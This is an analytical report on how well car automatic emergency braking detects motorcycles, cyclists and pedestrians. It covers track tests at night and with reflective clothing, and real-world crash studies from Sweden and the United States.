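The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) includes motorcycles in its public ratings. Its *Better detection of large trucks, motorcycles would improve front crash prevention* (2023) describes research with Canada's transport department in which five cars gave a warning in about nine of ten runs with a dummy car but only seven of ten with motorcycle targets. IIHS then replaced its old test, which used only a dummy car at up to 40 km/h. The new test adds a motorcycle target and a real semitrailer, at 50, 60 and 70 km/h. The motorcycle is either in the middle of the lane or to one side. Two-thirds of the points are for slowing down and one-third for warning at least 2.1 seconds before impact.

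Carmakers improved quickly. IIHS (2024) rated only three of the first ten small SUVs good or acceptable. By February 2025, 22 of the latest 30 vehicles reached that level, according to *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* (IIHS, 2025). In March 2026, when IIHS added the test to the requirements for its top award, the share was more than 77% of the 2026 models tested by then (IIHS, 2026). These groups contain different types of vehicle, so the figures do not measure the improvement exactly, but they suggest that carmakers respond to a motorcycle target once their ratings depend on it.

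Vehicles rated good still hit the motorcycle target in some tests. The Subaru Forester, the first SUV to earn a good rating, hit it in the 70 km/h tests after slowing by an average of 48 km/h. The Cadillac Lyriq is also rated good, and in NHTSA's tests it hit a stopped motorcycle in two of 26 runs at 50 to 70 km/h. All the vehicles rated acceptable in February 2025 hit the target in the 70 km/h tests, some with impact speeds above 40 km/h. All those rated poor hit it even in the 50 km/h tests with the target in the middle of the lane.

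Vans and large pickups lag behind. IIHS (2026) published its first crash-avoidance ratings for commercial vehicles in October 2026, and many were marginal or poor. The Mercedes-Benz Sprinter 2500 van earned a good rating in the test that includes motorcycles, so a large van can perform well.

Cyclists cannot rely on these ratings to judge how a vehicle will respond to them, since that would require tests with a bicycle target. In NHTSA's tests at 70 km/h, the Subaru was far better at avoiding a stopped bicycle than a stopped motorcycle, while the Cadillac was better at avoiding the motorcycle.

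## Bicycles in the dark and riders in reflective clothing

NHTSA ran its 2026 bicycle tests in daylight, and Euro NCAP also runs its standard cyclist tests by day. At night, a car's own headlights may be the only light on a cyclist ahead. For *The crash reduction potential of automatic emergency braking systems*, published in May 2025, David Kidd and colleagues at IIHS tested two cars by day and at night. The cars avoided or nearly avoided a bicycle ahead in daylight, but hardly slowed for it at night with low beams.

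### Typical crashes and the track tests

Kidd and colleagues first analysed US crashes between one passenger vehicle and one cyclist from 2018 to 2022, including 159,474 reported to police and 3,305 fatal ones. The vehicle and cyclist were on crossing paths in 56% of the police-reported crashes, but on parallel paths in 57% of the fatal ones. Speed may explain the difference, since estimates for 93 crashes in another database show that cars were much faster on parallel paths. The team then tested a 2023 Toyota RAV4 and a 2023 Subaru Forester.

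| | Crossing path | Parallel path |
|---|---|---|
| Most common speed of the car in crashes | 0 to 20 km/h | 65 km/h or more |
| Most common speed of the bicycle in crashes | 0 to 17 km/h | 0 to 17 km/h |
| Speed of the car in the tests | 40, 50 and 60 km/h | 50, 60 and 70 km/h |
| Result by day | Avoided or nearly avoided | Avoided or nearly avoided |
| Result at night, high beams | Not tested | Avoided or nearly avoided |
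| Result at night, low beams | Not tested | Slowed only marginally |

Cars in the crossing tests were going faster than in most crossing crashes. This makes the tests easier in one respect, because the cyclist is closer to straight ahead. A cyclist riding at 15 km/h on a collision course is 21° off the car's direction of travel when the car is going 40 km/h, but 56° off when it is going 10 km/h. The good results therefore don't show whether the cars would detect a cyclist at the lower speeds typical of crossing crashes. On parallel paths, only the 70 km/h test reached the speeds most common in crashes.

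### How far low beams reach

A low beam points slightly downwards and has a sharp upper edge, so that it doesn't dazzle other drivers. If the headlight is 0.65 m above the road and the edge drops by 1 cm per metre, then at 25 m the edge is 0.4 m above the road, a little over halfway up a bicycle's rear wheel. The rider's back is above the edge and gets only stray light. Many low beams reach higher on the kerb side, which helps if the cyclist is riding there.

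The light that falls on the rider is

light in lux = intensity in that direction in candela ÷ distance².

If a low beam sends 400 candela towards the back of a rider 25 m away, the rider receives 0.6 lux. A high beam sending 20,000 candela gives 32 lux at that distance, and still gives 0.6 lux at about seven times the distance. These intensities are illustrative.

According to Familienportal.NRW's *Good visibility through the dark season*, a German guide for parents, people become visible at night at 25 m in dark clothing, 40 m in light clothing and 140 m in reflective clothing. These distances are for human eyes, and a camera may detect people from nearer or farther away. The next table compares 25 m, and a more pessimistic 15 m, with the distance the example car needs to brake. It assumes a cyclist ahead travelling at 15 km/h, a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 9 m/s², the value that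 *Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems* (2019) also used for emergency braking.

| Car's speed | Distance to stop | Gap needed to slow to the cyclist's speed | Time to recognise a cyclist visible at 25 m | Time if visible at 15 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 15 m | 8 m | 1.7 s | 0.7 s |
| 60 km/h | 20 m | 12 m | 1.0 s | 0.2 s |
| 70 km/h | 27 m | 18 m | 0.5 s | None |

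From 70 km/h, the car needs more than 25 m to stop. It can still avoid a moving cyclist by slowing to their speed, but it has only half a second to recognise them. At 90 km/h, it needs a gap of 30 m, so a cyclist who becomes visible at 25 m appears too late. An alert human driver would hardly do better, since with a reaction time of one second and equally hard braking, they need a gap of 28 m at 70 km/h.

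At 50 km/h, however, 1.7 seconds should be enough, so the reach of the headlights doesn't fully explain the poor results unless the camera recognises a cyclist much later than a person would. The camera has to make out a narrow shape whose upper part is barely lit.

Radar needs no light, but it does not guarantee good performance at night. In IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022), eight small SUVs repeated a daytime pedestrian test in darkness. The Volkswagen Taos, which used only radar, did as well in the dark as by day, but its daytime result was the worst of the eight. The two best cars at night combined a camera with radar, but three others with the same combination did no better than the two cars that had only cameras. This is probably because some software waits for the camera to confirm what the radar has found, to prevent false activation.

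### What the benefit estimate means

Kidd and colleagues estimate that systems that did well in all crossing and parallel situations "could address" 28,600 of the crashes reported to police each year and 600 of the fatal ones. The totals for 2018 to 2022 average about 31,900 and 661 a year, so the estimate covers about 90% of both. "Address" here most likely means that a crash is of a type the system could respond to, since 90% is far too high for a forecast of how many crashes braking would prevent.

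Haus concluded that even an idealised system cannot avoid every crash, and the best settings in her Michigan simulations avoided half. If the same share applied to the American estimate, fitting the systems to every car would prevent 14,300 police-reported crashes and 300 fatal ones a year. The actual share could differ a lot, since her sample was small and included only frontal collisions.

Neither tested car meets the condition of performing well in every scenario. Parallel-path crashes make up about 377 of the 661 fatal crashes a year, and the tests suggest that cars like these would prevent few of those that happen in the dark on low beams. The estimate also leaves out crashes with heavy trucks and those involving several vehicles, which is partly why 600 is so far below the 1,105 cyclists killed in 2022.

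### The experiment with reflective strips

Reflective clothing lets drivers see people from much further away. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested whether it also helps cameras detect them, using the 2023 Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester. Each car approached a crosswalk at 40 km/h as an adult dummy crossed from one side or the other.

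The dummy wore black clothing, white clothing, a reflective jacket with black trousers, or black clothing with reflective strips 3 cm wide on the limbs and joints. The crosswalk was unlit or had street lighting of 10 or 20 lux; the US Federal Highway Administration recommends 20. The cars used low beams, except in one extra test with black clothing and no street lighting. The researchers made up to three runs for each combination, skipping the third if the first two were clear failures or near-complete stops.

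IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average reduction in speed. The three figures in each cell are for no street lighting, 10 lux and 20 lux:

| | Honda | Mazda | Subaru |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black clothing | 0%, 9%, 39% | 30%, 31%, 84% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| White clothing | 0%, 95%, 62% | 38%, 33%, 32% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Reflective jacket | 0%, 0%, 0% | 53%, 58%, 62% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
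| Reflective strips | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 0%, 0% | 100%, 82%, 100% |
| Black clothing, high beams, no street lighting | 40% | 68% | 100% |

The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of its 55 runs and the Mazda in 88% of its 59. The Subaru hit it once in 53 runs. IIHS says the Subaru slowed by more than 80% in that run, but this is hard to reconcile with the table. The number of runs implies that the Subaru made five with reflective strips at 10 lux. If it stopped completely in four of them and the average speed reduction was 82%, it slowed by only about 10% in the fifth.

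People recognise someone walking from the movement of a few bright points on the joints, which is why safety clothing often has strips there. Kidd and Spivey suggest that software may register strips on black clothing as separate pieces rather than as a complete person. Alternatively, the strips may overexpose part of the image while the black clothing between them disappears.

The Mazda's results suggest that the pattern of the reflective strips matters more than brightness, at least for that car. On the unlit road, it slowed more for the reflective jacket than for black clothing, although the jacket has a much larger reflective surface than the strips. The Honda did not slow for the jacket or the strips.

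Kidd and Spivey also warn that fixed specifications for test dummies may encourage carmakers to design software too narrowly. In IIHS's standard tests, the pedestrian dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers. The Honda had earned the second-highest rating, "advanced", in the institute's night test with that outfit. Buyers could therefore learn little from the rating about how the car would respond to a person dressed differently. Palao described the same problem in Euro NCAP's earlier tests.

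Three cars and a few runs per combination are too few to estimate the effect precisely. For example, the Honda slowed less for white clothing at 20 lux than at 10 lux, for no obvious reason. But two of the cars never braked for reflective strips at any level of street lighting, which is unlikely to be chance.

### The ADAC test of October 2026

Some newer cars also have trouble with reflective clothing. ADAC tested a Mercedes CLA, Tesla Model Y, BYD Seal, Hyundai Tucson, Dacia Duster and Opel Astra in the dark. Hesse (2026) reports in *ADAC-Studie* that all six avoided an adult dummy in an ordinary high-visibility vest, but almost all reacted too late or not at all when it wore standard reflective workwear. All six also detected a child dummy in dark clothing, but nearly all failed when it wore reflective clothing and a school bag. Only the Mercedes detected a child dummy in reflective clothing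 that ran out from behind a parked car.

ADAC based the runs on Euro NCAP's night tests but determined a separate reference speed for each car, so the results can't be used to rank the six cars. They can be used to compare how each car responded to different clothing. Changing from dark to reflective clothing made nearly every car fail with the child. Hesse gives no speeds or numbers of runs, so it is unclear how far the cars were from stopping in time.

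ADAC suspects that the main fault is in how the software classifies people, not in the sensors, and that updates could fix many of the problems. The results support this, because the cars could brake for the same child in dark clothing. The difference between the vest and the workwear, like the Mazda's results, also suggests that particular patterns of reflective material cause problems for the software.

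Cars had become better at detecting pedestrians in ordinary clothing at night. In AAA's tests at 40 km/h, four cars avoided a crossing pedestrian at night 60% of the time in 2025, up from 0% in its 2019 tests, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*. When the pedestrian wore the high-visibility clothing used by roadside assistance workers, the results ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. Better detection of pedestrians in ordinary clothing evidently does not guarantee better detection of those in reflective clothing. WinFuture's *ADAC schlägt Alarm* (2026) notes that Euro NCAP has tested automatic braking at night since 2016 but has not varied the clothing.

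ADAC still advises people to wear reflective clothing, and the distances given earlier support that advice. A driver doing 70 km/h behind a cyclist doing 15 km/h has 1.6 seconds before reaching the cyclist if the cyclist becomes visible at 25 m, and 9 seconds if the cyclist becomes visible at 140 m. Automatic braking is a backup for the driver, so it would make little sense to give up those extra seconds to suit the software.

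### What applies to cyclists

IIHS's president, David Harkey, said safety clothing may keep these systems from detecting the people who wear it, including cyclists. But IIHS, AAA and ADAC all used pedestrian dummies, so none of them measured how a car responds to a cyclist in reflective clothing.

The software could plausibly fail in a similar way with cyclists because it learns to recognise them from examples, as it does pedestrians. If few people in the training images wear reflective strips, the software may also fail to recognise a cyclist who wears them. E-scooter riders are the greatest concern because their outline is closest to that of the dummies and they cross the road much faster.

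The size of the effect could be quite different for cyclists. Even if reflective strips break up the rider's outline, the software may still recognise the wheels or the pedalling legs, and the bicycle's metal frame returns a radar echo. A cyclist riding parallel to the car may also stay in view longer than a pedestrian crossing the road. But a bicycle is narrow when seen from behind, and software trained less on bicycles in the dark may need more light to recognise one.

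The Subaru Forester shows that pedestrian and bicycle test results are unreliable predictors of each other. On an unlit road with low beams, a 2023 Forester stopped for a pedestrian in black, which takes about 10 m from 40 km/h. A car at 50 km/h needs a gap of only 8 m to avoid hitting a cyclist riding ahead at 15 km/h. Yet in the bicycle tests, a Forester of the same model year using low beams slowed only slightly behind the bicycle.

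The low beams therefore lit the pedestrian well enough at the necessary distance, so the failure when approaching the bicycle from behind at the lowest test speed looks more like a problem of recognition than of range. This conclusion is tentative because Kidd and colleagues summarise the night results for both cars and all three speeds together, and the Forester may have done better at 50 km/h than at 70 km/h.

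### Headlights

High beams are the remedy with the best evidence. They brought both cars in the bicycle tests close to their daytime performance, and they helped the Honda and the Mazda detect a pedestrian in black. In IIHS's tests of eight SUVs, leaving out the Taos, darkness generally lowered a car rated "superior" by one level with high beams and by two with low beams. High beams do not make a weak system effective, though. IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* reports that the cars that earned no credit barely slowed, or did not slow at all, in several scenarios with either beam.

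Automatic high beams switch on when the road ahead is dark and empty, which helps drivers who would otherwise leave the low beams on. But they switch back to low beams when another car approaches. If this happens as a driver is about to overtake a cyclist, the camera loses much of the light on the cyclist just when the driver has to watch the oncoming car. Adaptive headlights can avoid this by shading only the area around the oncoming car and keeping the rest of the road brightly lit. Their effect on automatic braking for cyclists still needs testing.

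Buyers can't judge how well a car's automatic braking works at night by the quality of its headlights. IIHS rated the headlights on the Honda CR-V and the Volvo XC40 good, but these cars' braking systems did worst with low beams on. The Toyota C-HR's system did best with low beams on, even though its headlights were rated poor.

### Thermal cameras

A thermal camera records the heat that people give off, so it needs no headlights. The wavelength at which a warm surface radiates most strongly is

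wavelength in micrometres = 2,898 ÷ temperature in kelvin.

Skin at 30°C (303 K) radiates most strongly at a wavelength of 9.6 micrometres, about 17 times that of green light. Ordinary windscreen glass blocks this radiation, so a thermal camera behind it needs a special window. *Windshield Integration of Thermal and Color Fusion for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) proposes combining a thermal camera with an ordinary colour camera.

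The paper aims to determine the minimum specifications for the thermal sensor and lens from field trials of how far away the system detects pedestrians. Its benchmark is the US braking standard that takes effect in 2029, which requires a car travelling at 60 km/h to avoid a pedestrian in less than 0.2 lux. The example car needs 20 m to stop from that speed. If recognition takes half a second, the system must detect the pedestrian at about 29 m, slightly beyond the 25 m at which people see someone in dark clothing.

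According to the paper, current systems combining a camera and radar handle most situations above 500 lux but fail at night. That is too sweeping, given AAA's results and the Subaru's success with pedestrians, but it fairly describes the bicycle tests on low beams.

A thermal camera should also be much less affected by reflective strips, because it doesn't depend on reflected light. It would have more trouble on a hot evening, when the road and buildings may be nearly as warm as the rider. The bicycle is usually about as cool as its surroundings, so the image may show a person clearly but with few clues that they are riding. The system might then brake for them as if they were a pedestrian. On a parallel path this matters less than missing them, but on a crossing path the system could wrongly predict where they will go.

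### Bicycle lights and reflectors

A rear light or reflector can make a cyclist visible long before low beams light up their back. A camera can use the light or reflection to detect an object but not to identify it, since a single red light could be a nearby bicycle or a motorcycle further away. Radar could distinguish the two by measuring distance and speed. None of the experiments above tested bicycle lights or reflectors, so it is not known how much they help automatic braking, or whether they sometimes interfere with it as reflective strips do.

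Pedal reflectors could give software a better clue because they move up and down as the cyclist pedals. At 70 turns a minute, one turn takes 0.86 seconds, during which a car at 70 km/h gains 13 m on a cyclist at 15 km/h. If the camera picks up the reflectors at 140 m, it can observe several turns and leave ample room to brake. But the software would have to interpret movement over many frames, and the Honda and the Mazda apparently failed to do this with the strips on a walking dummy's joints. Spoke reflectors, which the police recommend according to WinFuture, are more useful when a cyclist crosses the car's path because they face sideways.

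Many cyclists also ride without lights. Visual Expert's *Bicycle Conspicuity Aids* cites a study in which only 28% of cyclists complied with a law requiring them. A system that relied on lights to detect cyclists would miss many of the riders drivers find hardest to see.

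## What crash records show

To estimate how many crashes with cyclists automatic braking prevents, researchers compare the crash records of cars that brake automatically for cyclists with those of cars that don't. Track tests don't show this, because in real traffic most drivers brake for themselves and some switch the system off. The best estimates so far are that the systems prevent between a tenth and a fifth of crashes with cyclists, but that range is uncertain.

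### Estimating the effect without knowing distance driven

Crash researchers rarely know how far private cars have driven, so they usually can't calculate crashes per kilometre, as Waymo can for its own cars. Without the distance, they can't tell whether a car hit no cyclists last year because its braking system is excellent or because it was hardly driven.

Quasi-induced exposure gets around this by using a second type of crash as a substitute for distance. Researchers choose a crash that the system should not affect, usually one in which another vehicle runs into the back of the car. A car that spends more time in traffic suffers more of these rear hits, whether or not it can detect cyclists. The researchers then calculate

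odds ratio = (cyclists hit ÷ rear hits, for cars with the system) ÷ (cyclists hit ÷ rear hits, for cars without it)

effectiveness = 1 − odds ratio.

Amin, Kullgren and Tingvall (2025), in *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems to Reduce Risk of Crash*, counted these crashes in Sweden:

| | Cyclists hit | Rear hits | Cyclists per rear hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars with cyclist detection | 379 | 786 | 0.482 |
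| Cars without it | 2,959 | 4,898 | 0.604 |

The odds ratio is 0.482 ÷ 0.604 = 0.798, so cars with the system hit about 20% fewer cyclists than expected. The margin of error is

1.96 × 0.798 × √(1/379 + 1/786 + 1/2,959 + 1/4,898) = 0.104,

or about 10 percentage points either way. This is a 95% margin, as are the others below. The smallest count matters most. The 379 cyclists hit by cars with the system account for 59% of the sum under the root, so adding more crashes of older cars would hardly make the result more precise.

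The method works only if the system does not change how often the car is hit from behind. That is doubtful, because a car that brakes hard by itself may surprise the driver behind. Cicchino, in *Effects of a Bicyclist Detection System on Police-Reported Bicycle Crashes* (2023), cites her earlier finding that cars with automatic braking were hit from behind 20% more often per insured year. If a system did nothing for cyclists but raised rear hits by 20%, the odds ratio would be 1 ÷ 1.2 = 0.83, and the system would appear to prevent 17% of cyclist crashes.

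That is uncomfortably close to the Swedish result, but the bias is probably much smaller in the Swedish study. *Effects on crash risk of automatic emergency braking systems* (Kullgren, Amin and Tingvall, 2023), an earlier study using the same method, reports that most cars in both groups already braked automatically for other cars at low speed, so both groups should have had a similar problem with drivers behind them. Those simpler systems may occasionally have braked for a cyclist too, which would make the estimate too low.

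Rear hits also tend to happen on faster roads than cyclist crashes. In the 2025 data, cars without cyclist detection hit 163 cyclists for every 100 rear hits on roads with limits up to 50 km/h, but only 7 on faster roads. Where the speed limit was known, cars with the system had 67% of their rear hits on the faster roads, compared with 63% for the other cars. That difference alone would make cars with the system appear to hit 9% fewer cyclists, but it can't explain the whole result, because they also hit fewer cyclists in each speed-limit group.

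People who pay extra for a safety system may already be more careful drivers, and newer cars tend to crash less for other reasons. Researchers can correct for some of this with regression, which estimates the system's effect while holding factors such as driver age and model year constant.

### Early systems from Subaru and Volvo

Cicchino studied the first two generations of EyeSight, Subaru's driver-assistance system, in the United States. Both could detect cyclists on parallel paths but not on crossing paths. EyeSight was optional on the 2013 to 2020 models she studied, so she could compare cars of the same model with and without it. The cars had 856 crashes with cyclists in 16 states between 2014 and 2020.

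She measured exposure in three ways: insured vehicle years (one car insured for one year), crashes in which another vehicle hit the car's rear, and crashes in which another vehicle hit its side. The table gives the estimated reduction in crashes, with the 95% range for the first method. A minus sign means more crashes.

| | Parallel path | Crossing path | All bicycle crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per insured vehicle year | 29% (4 to 47%) | 5% (−21 to 26%) | 9% (−8 to 23%) |
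| Compared with rear hits | 28% | 1% | 7% |
| Compared with side hits | 31% | 5% | 13% |

Only the 29% figure is statistically significant. The other two figures for parallel paths are almost the same, but they are based on fewer crashes because two large states, New York and Washington, did not record where vehicles were hit. Extra rear hits probably did not inflate the result. If they had, the middle row would show a larger effect than the bottom one, but it shows a smaller one. In this dataset, EyeSight raised rear hits by only 3%.

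The overall result follows roughly from the mix of crashes. Of the crashes between one vehicle and one cyclist, 34% were on parallel paths and 47% on crossing paths. If the remaining 19%, which Cicchino could not classify, were unaffected, the expected reduction is

0.34 × 29% + 0.47 × 5% ≈ 12%,

which is close to the 9% she found. If EyeSight had worked equally well on crossing paths, the same calculation would give 23%.

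The division into parallel and crossing paths is approximate. Eight states recorded the directions the car and the cyclist had been travelling in, so a crash in which a car turned across a cyclist riding beside it could count as parallel. For the other states, Cicchino inferred the path from what the cyclist was doing. The share of parallel crashes is lower in national data, so some of the 283 she counted were probably of another type. If so, EyeSight prevented more than 29% of the crashes it was designed for.

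The third generation of EyeSight can also detect crossing cyclists. IIHS's *Subaru's bicyclist detection shows positive results* says this version was too new to evaluate when Cicchino's study came out. No later study of its effect on bicycle crashes appears to have been published. The 2023 Forester, which has this version, avoided or nearly avoided crossing cyclists in daylight track tests. IIHS also reports Cicchino's caution that her results do not clearly show whether EyeSight prevents fatal crashes, which tend to happen at higher speeds.

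Volvo offered cyclist detection from 2012. Isaksson-Hellman and Lindman, in *Real-World Evaluation of Driver Assistance Systems for Vulnerable Road Users* (2019), analysed Swedish insurance claims from 2015 to 2017. Isaksson-Hellman worked for the insurer and Lindman for Volvo. Cars with cyclist detection had 27 collisions with cyclists in 133,916 insured vehicle years, and cars without it had 56 in 285,012. Both groups had about 2 collisions per 10,000 insured vehicle years.

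All but four of the 27 cars had the first version of the system, which detected only cyclists riding in the same direction as the car. Collisions with such cyclists made up about 3% of car-to-cyclist crashes in earlier Swedish data, so even a perfect system of this kind would have prevented about one collision among these cars. The collisions therefore do not mean that the system failed, and Isaksson-Hellman and Lindman did not estimate its effect.

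The gap between 3% in Sweden and 34% in the American study is partly due to different definitions. The Swedish figure covers only cyclists going the same way as the car, while Cicchino also counted those coming towards it. Insurance claims also include minor collisions and opened doors, which reduce the share of any one crash type. An effect measured for parallel paths in one country therefore can't simply be applied to another country's crashes.

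### Two Swedish studies of cyclist detection

The two larger Swedish studies use STRADA, a national register of injury crashes reported by the police and emergency hospitals. Kullgren and colleagues included 1,105 cyclists hit between 2015 and 2020 by cars from those model years. Amin and colleagues extended both ranges to 2012–2022 and included 3,374 cyclists. Each figure in the table is the estimated percentage reduction in cyclists hit, and a minus sign again means an increase:

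| | 2023 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions | 21 ± 17 | 20 ± 10 |
| Daylight | 20 ± 19 | 20 ± 12 |
| Darkness | −9 ± 61 | 20 ± 25 |
| Good visibility | 11 ± 21 | 20 ± 12 |
| Rain, fog or snow | 53 ± 31 | 25 ± 29 |
| Slower roads | 15 ± 35 | 18 ± 15 |
| Faster roads | 26 ± 24 | 43 ± 28 |
| Junctions | – | 13 ± 18 |
| Straight roads | – | 34 ± 15 |

"Slower" means speed limits up to 40 km/h in the first study and up to 50 km/h in the second. For pedestrians, the estimated reduction rose from 8% (±15) to 20% (±10).

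Both studies found a reduction of about 20% for cyclists, but they overlap, because the second should include all of the first study's crashes. When those are subtracted using the published counts, the crashes that Amin and colleagues added show a reduction of 20% (±13) by themselves, so the first result was not just luck.

Neither study establishes that the systems help at night, and their results for darkness, the most important point of apparent disagreement, don't contradict each other. Kullgren and colleagues reported no reduction in the dark, but their data included only 20 cyclists hit in darkness by cars with the system. Their result is compatible with anything from 52% fewer crashes to 70% more. The second study had 60 such cyclists, and its range, from 45% fewer to 5% more, lies entirely inside the first.

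Amin and colleagues suggest that newer sensors may explain the better result, but they did not compare older and newer cars. The studies may also define darkness differently, since the first treated twilight as a separate category and the second classed almost every crash as happening in daylight or darkness. In track tests, the two cars in *The crash reduction potential of automatic emergency braking systems* hardly slowed for a bicycle at night on low beams, which is a reason to doubt a benefit on unlit roads, though street lighting may help in towns.

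In rain, fog and snow, the first study found a statistically significant 53% reduction for cyclists, but the second found no significant reduction. Kullgren and colleagues suggest that the system may detect people in bad weather better than drivers do, which is possible, especially in cars with radar. However, the 53% figure depends on only 12 cyclists hit by cars with the system. With 41 cyclists, the estimate fell by half, as striking early results often do when more data is added. The ranges overlap, so the effect in bad weather is uncertain but not disproved. For pedestrians, the 2025 study did find a significant reduction of 34% (±21) in these conditions.

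The difference between straight roads and junctions fits the American evidence. Many cyclists on straight roads are riding ahead of the car, where even early systems could detect them, while those at junctions more often cross its path. But the ranges overlap here too, and some cyclists on straight roads are also crossing. The large effect on faster roads is based on only 19 cyclists hit by cars with the system.

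### Whether the remaining crashes are less severe

Automatic braking that starts too late to prevent a crash should still reduce the impact speed. Amin and colleagues looked for this effect in hospital records of 1,256 injured cyclists. The hospitals graded injuries from 1 to 6, with 3 or more counted as serious.

| | Cars with cyclist detection | Cars without it |
|---|---|---|
| Injured cyclists | 145 | 1,111 |
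| Serious injury | 9 (6.2%) | 86 (7.7%) |
| Average risk of lasting impairment of at least 1% | 22.2% | 21.5% |
| Average risk of lasting impairment of at least 10% | 4.5% | 3.8% |

None of these differences is significant. Amin and colleagues suggest that the systems completely avoid about a fifth of potential crashes and don't brake at all in the other four-fifths. They think designers may have made the systems too reluctant to brake, to limit false activation.

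This explanation doesn't follow from the injury figures, though it is plausible. Suppose cars without the system hit 100 cyclists and seriously injure 10 of them. If the system prevents 20 of the milder crashes and slows the car enough to turn two serious injuries into minor ones, cars still hit 80 cyclists and seriously injure eight. The share seriously injured is still 10%, even though braking made some crashes less severe. Comparing only the crashes that still happen can therefore hide a benefit.

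Comparing the number of serious injuries with the number of rear hits would be better. With the counts above, this gives 35% fewer serious injuries, but the margin of error is 45 percentage points. Nine serious injuries are too few to tell whether the systems protect cyclists from the worst crashes.

A 20% reduction is disappointing compared with the forecasts. Amin and colleagues cite simulations in which automatic braking reduced pedestrians' risk of death by 84 to 87%, and Haus's best settings avoided half of the cyclist collisions in her sample. Part of the difference arises because simulations often assume that the driver does nothing, whereas in traffic an attentive driver would have avoided many of the crashes that a system could prevent.

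### The American carmakers' data

The largest dataset comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and NHTSA share data. PARTS (2025) matched the equipment records of 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023 with police reports from 16 states. Vehicles with automatic braking for pedestrians had 9% fewer frontal crashes with people outside vehicles (range 3 to 14%). Automatic braking that responds to other vehicles reduced rear-end crashes by 49%.

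The 9% is not an estimate for cyclists. The category combines pedestrians, cyclists, people on scooters and wheelchair users, and the overall effect is an average:

overall effect = share of pedestrians × effect for pedestrians + share of others × effect for others.

If pedestrians made up 80% of the group, an overall effect of 9% could mean that the systems prevent 9% of crashes with pedestrians and with everyone else, 11% with pedestrians and none with the others, or 5% with pedestrians and 25% with the others. HLDI's *Effect of Subaru EyeSight on pedestrian-related bodily injury liability claim frequencies*, an early insurance study, has a similar problem because it used claims for injury without vehicle damage, which can come from either pedestrians or cyclists.

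IIHS found that front crash prevention reduced rear-end crashes with motorcycles by 41%, compared with 53% for passenger vehicles. Motorcycles are narrow, as bicycles are, so narrowness is not the whole difficulty. In a rear-end crash, the motorcycle is ahead of the car in the same lane, while many pedestrians and cyclists come from the side and leave the system less time. This may explain much of the difference between 41% and 9%.

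The PARTS result also depends heavily on its statistical corrections. Tables in PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) imply that 25.2% of the vehicles that hit someone had pedestrian braking, compared with 32.2% of those that suffered a rear hit. Without any corrections, the odds ratio is

(0.252 ÷ 0.748) ÷ (0.322 ÷ 0.678) = 0.71,

a reduction of 29%. The 2025 estimate of 9% corrects for the driver's age and sex, the model year, the state, the lighting and other factors. The two reports do not use exactly the same crashes, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Most of the apparent benefit probably comes from differences between the vehicles, their drivers and the places they drive.

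Amin and colleagues and Kullgren and colleagues calculated the Swedish results as simple odds ratios, without such corrections. They looked separately at roads and lighting, but not at the age of the driver or the car. Their 20% figure might shrink considerably with the same corrections. It might also be right, since Swedish drivers and cars differ from American ones and both teams looked specifically at cars that detect cyclists.

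One of the American corrections could be too strong. Nearly all recent models have automatic braking, so there are few similar vehicles without it to compare them with. PARTS therefore measured how crash rates changed with each model year up to 2019 among vehicles without the system, and assumed the same trend continued until 2023. If newer vehicles stopped improving in other respects after 2019, this correction would understate the braking system's effect.

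Extra rear hits would have the opposite effect. If rear hits rose by 3%, as they did with EyeSight, the estimate would fall from 9% to 6%. PARTS says a separate study using vehicles' actual mileage supports the use of rear hits, so the bias may be small.

### Injury results and newer vehicles

PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (November 2025) divided the crashes by severity and compared each group with the same set of crashes in which the car was hit from behind. This avoids the problem in the Swedish comparison of injuries.

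| Crashes with people outside vehicles | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported or possible injury | 8.5% | 3.6 to 13.2% |
| Moderate or worse injury | 7.9% | 2.1 to 13.3% |
| Serious or fatal injury | 10.0% | 1.5 to 17.8% |

The reduction hardly grows with injury severity, which agrees with the Swedish finding. If the systems often slowed vehicles without preventing the crash, it should grow, because some serious injuries would become minor ones. However, the ranges are too wide to rule out a moderate effect. The severity ratings also come from police officers at the scene, who can miss internal injuries or overestimate minor ones.

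Automatic braking reduced rear-end crashes by 46% in model years 2015–2017 and by 52% in model years 2021–2023, according to MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time*. The estimated reductions in crashes involving people outside vehicles were also larger for newer models, but the increase was not statistically significant. The data end in 2023, so they can't show the effect of Euro NCAP's 2026 tests or any later improvement in the systems.

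The PARTS data record which systems a vehicle had when it left the factory, but not whether the driver had switched them off. The results therefore measure the effect of having a car with the system. The effect could be larger if the system were always on.

### The 2026 finding on people aged 15 to 19

In August 2026, PARTS reported that vehicles with pedestrian braking were overrepresented in crashes with people aged 15 to 19 outside vehicles. This study did not estimate effectiveness. It only calculated what share of the vehicles that hit someone had the system:

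| Age of the person hit | Crashes | Vehicles with pedestrian braking |
|---|---|---|
| 15 to 19 | 618 | 29.3% |
| 20 to 64 | 4,698 | 24.0% |
| 65 and over | 1,280 | 28.8% |

A high share could mean that the systems work less well for teenagers. PARTS suggests that teenagers may take more risks and appear in front of the vehicle with less warning, but it could not test this. A high share could also mean that teenagers spend more time where people drive newer cars. The researchers could check for such patterns among drivers by looking at rear hits, but they could not do the same for people outside the vehicles, because rear hits don't involve them.

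A rough calculation suggests that braking performance can't fully explain the differences in the table. If it did, and the systems prevented 8.5% of these crashes overall, they would prevent about 14% of crashes with people aged 20 to 64 but cause 12% more crashes with teenagers. That is hard to believe, so at least part of the difference probably comes from where, when or how teenagers encounter these vehicles.

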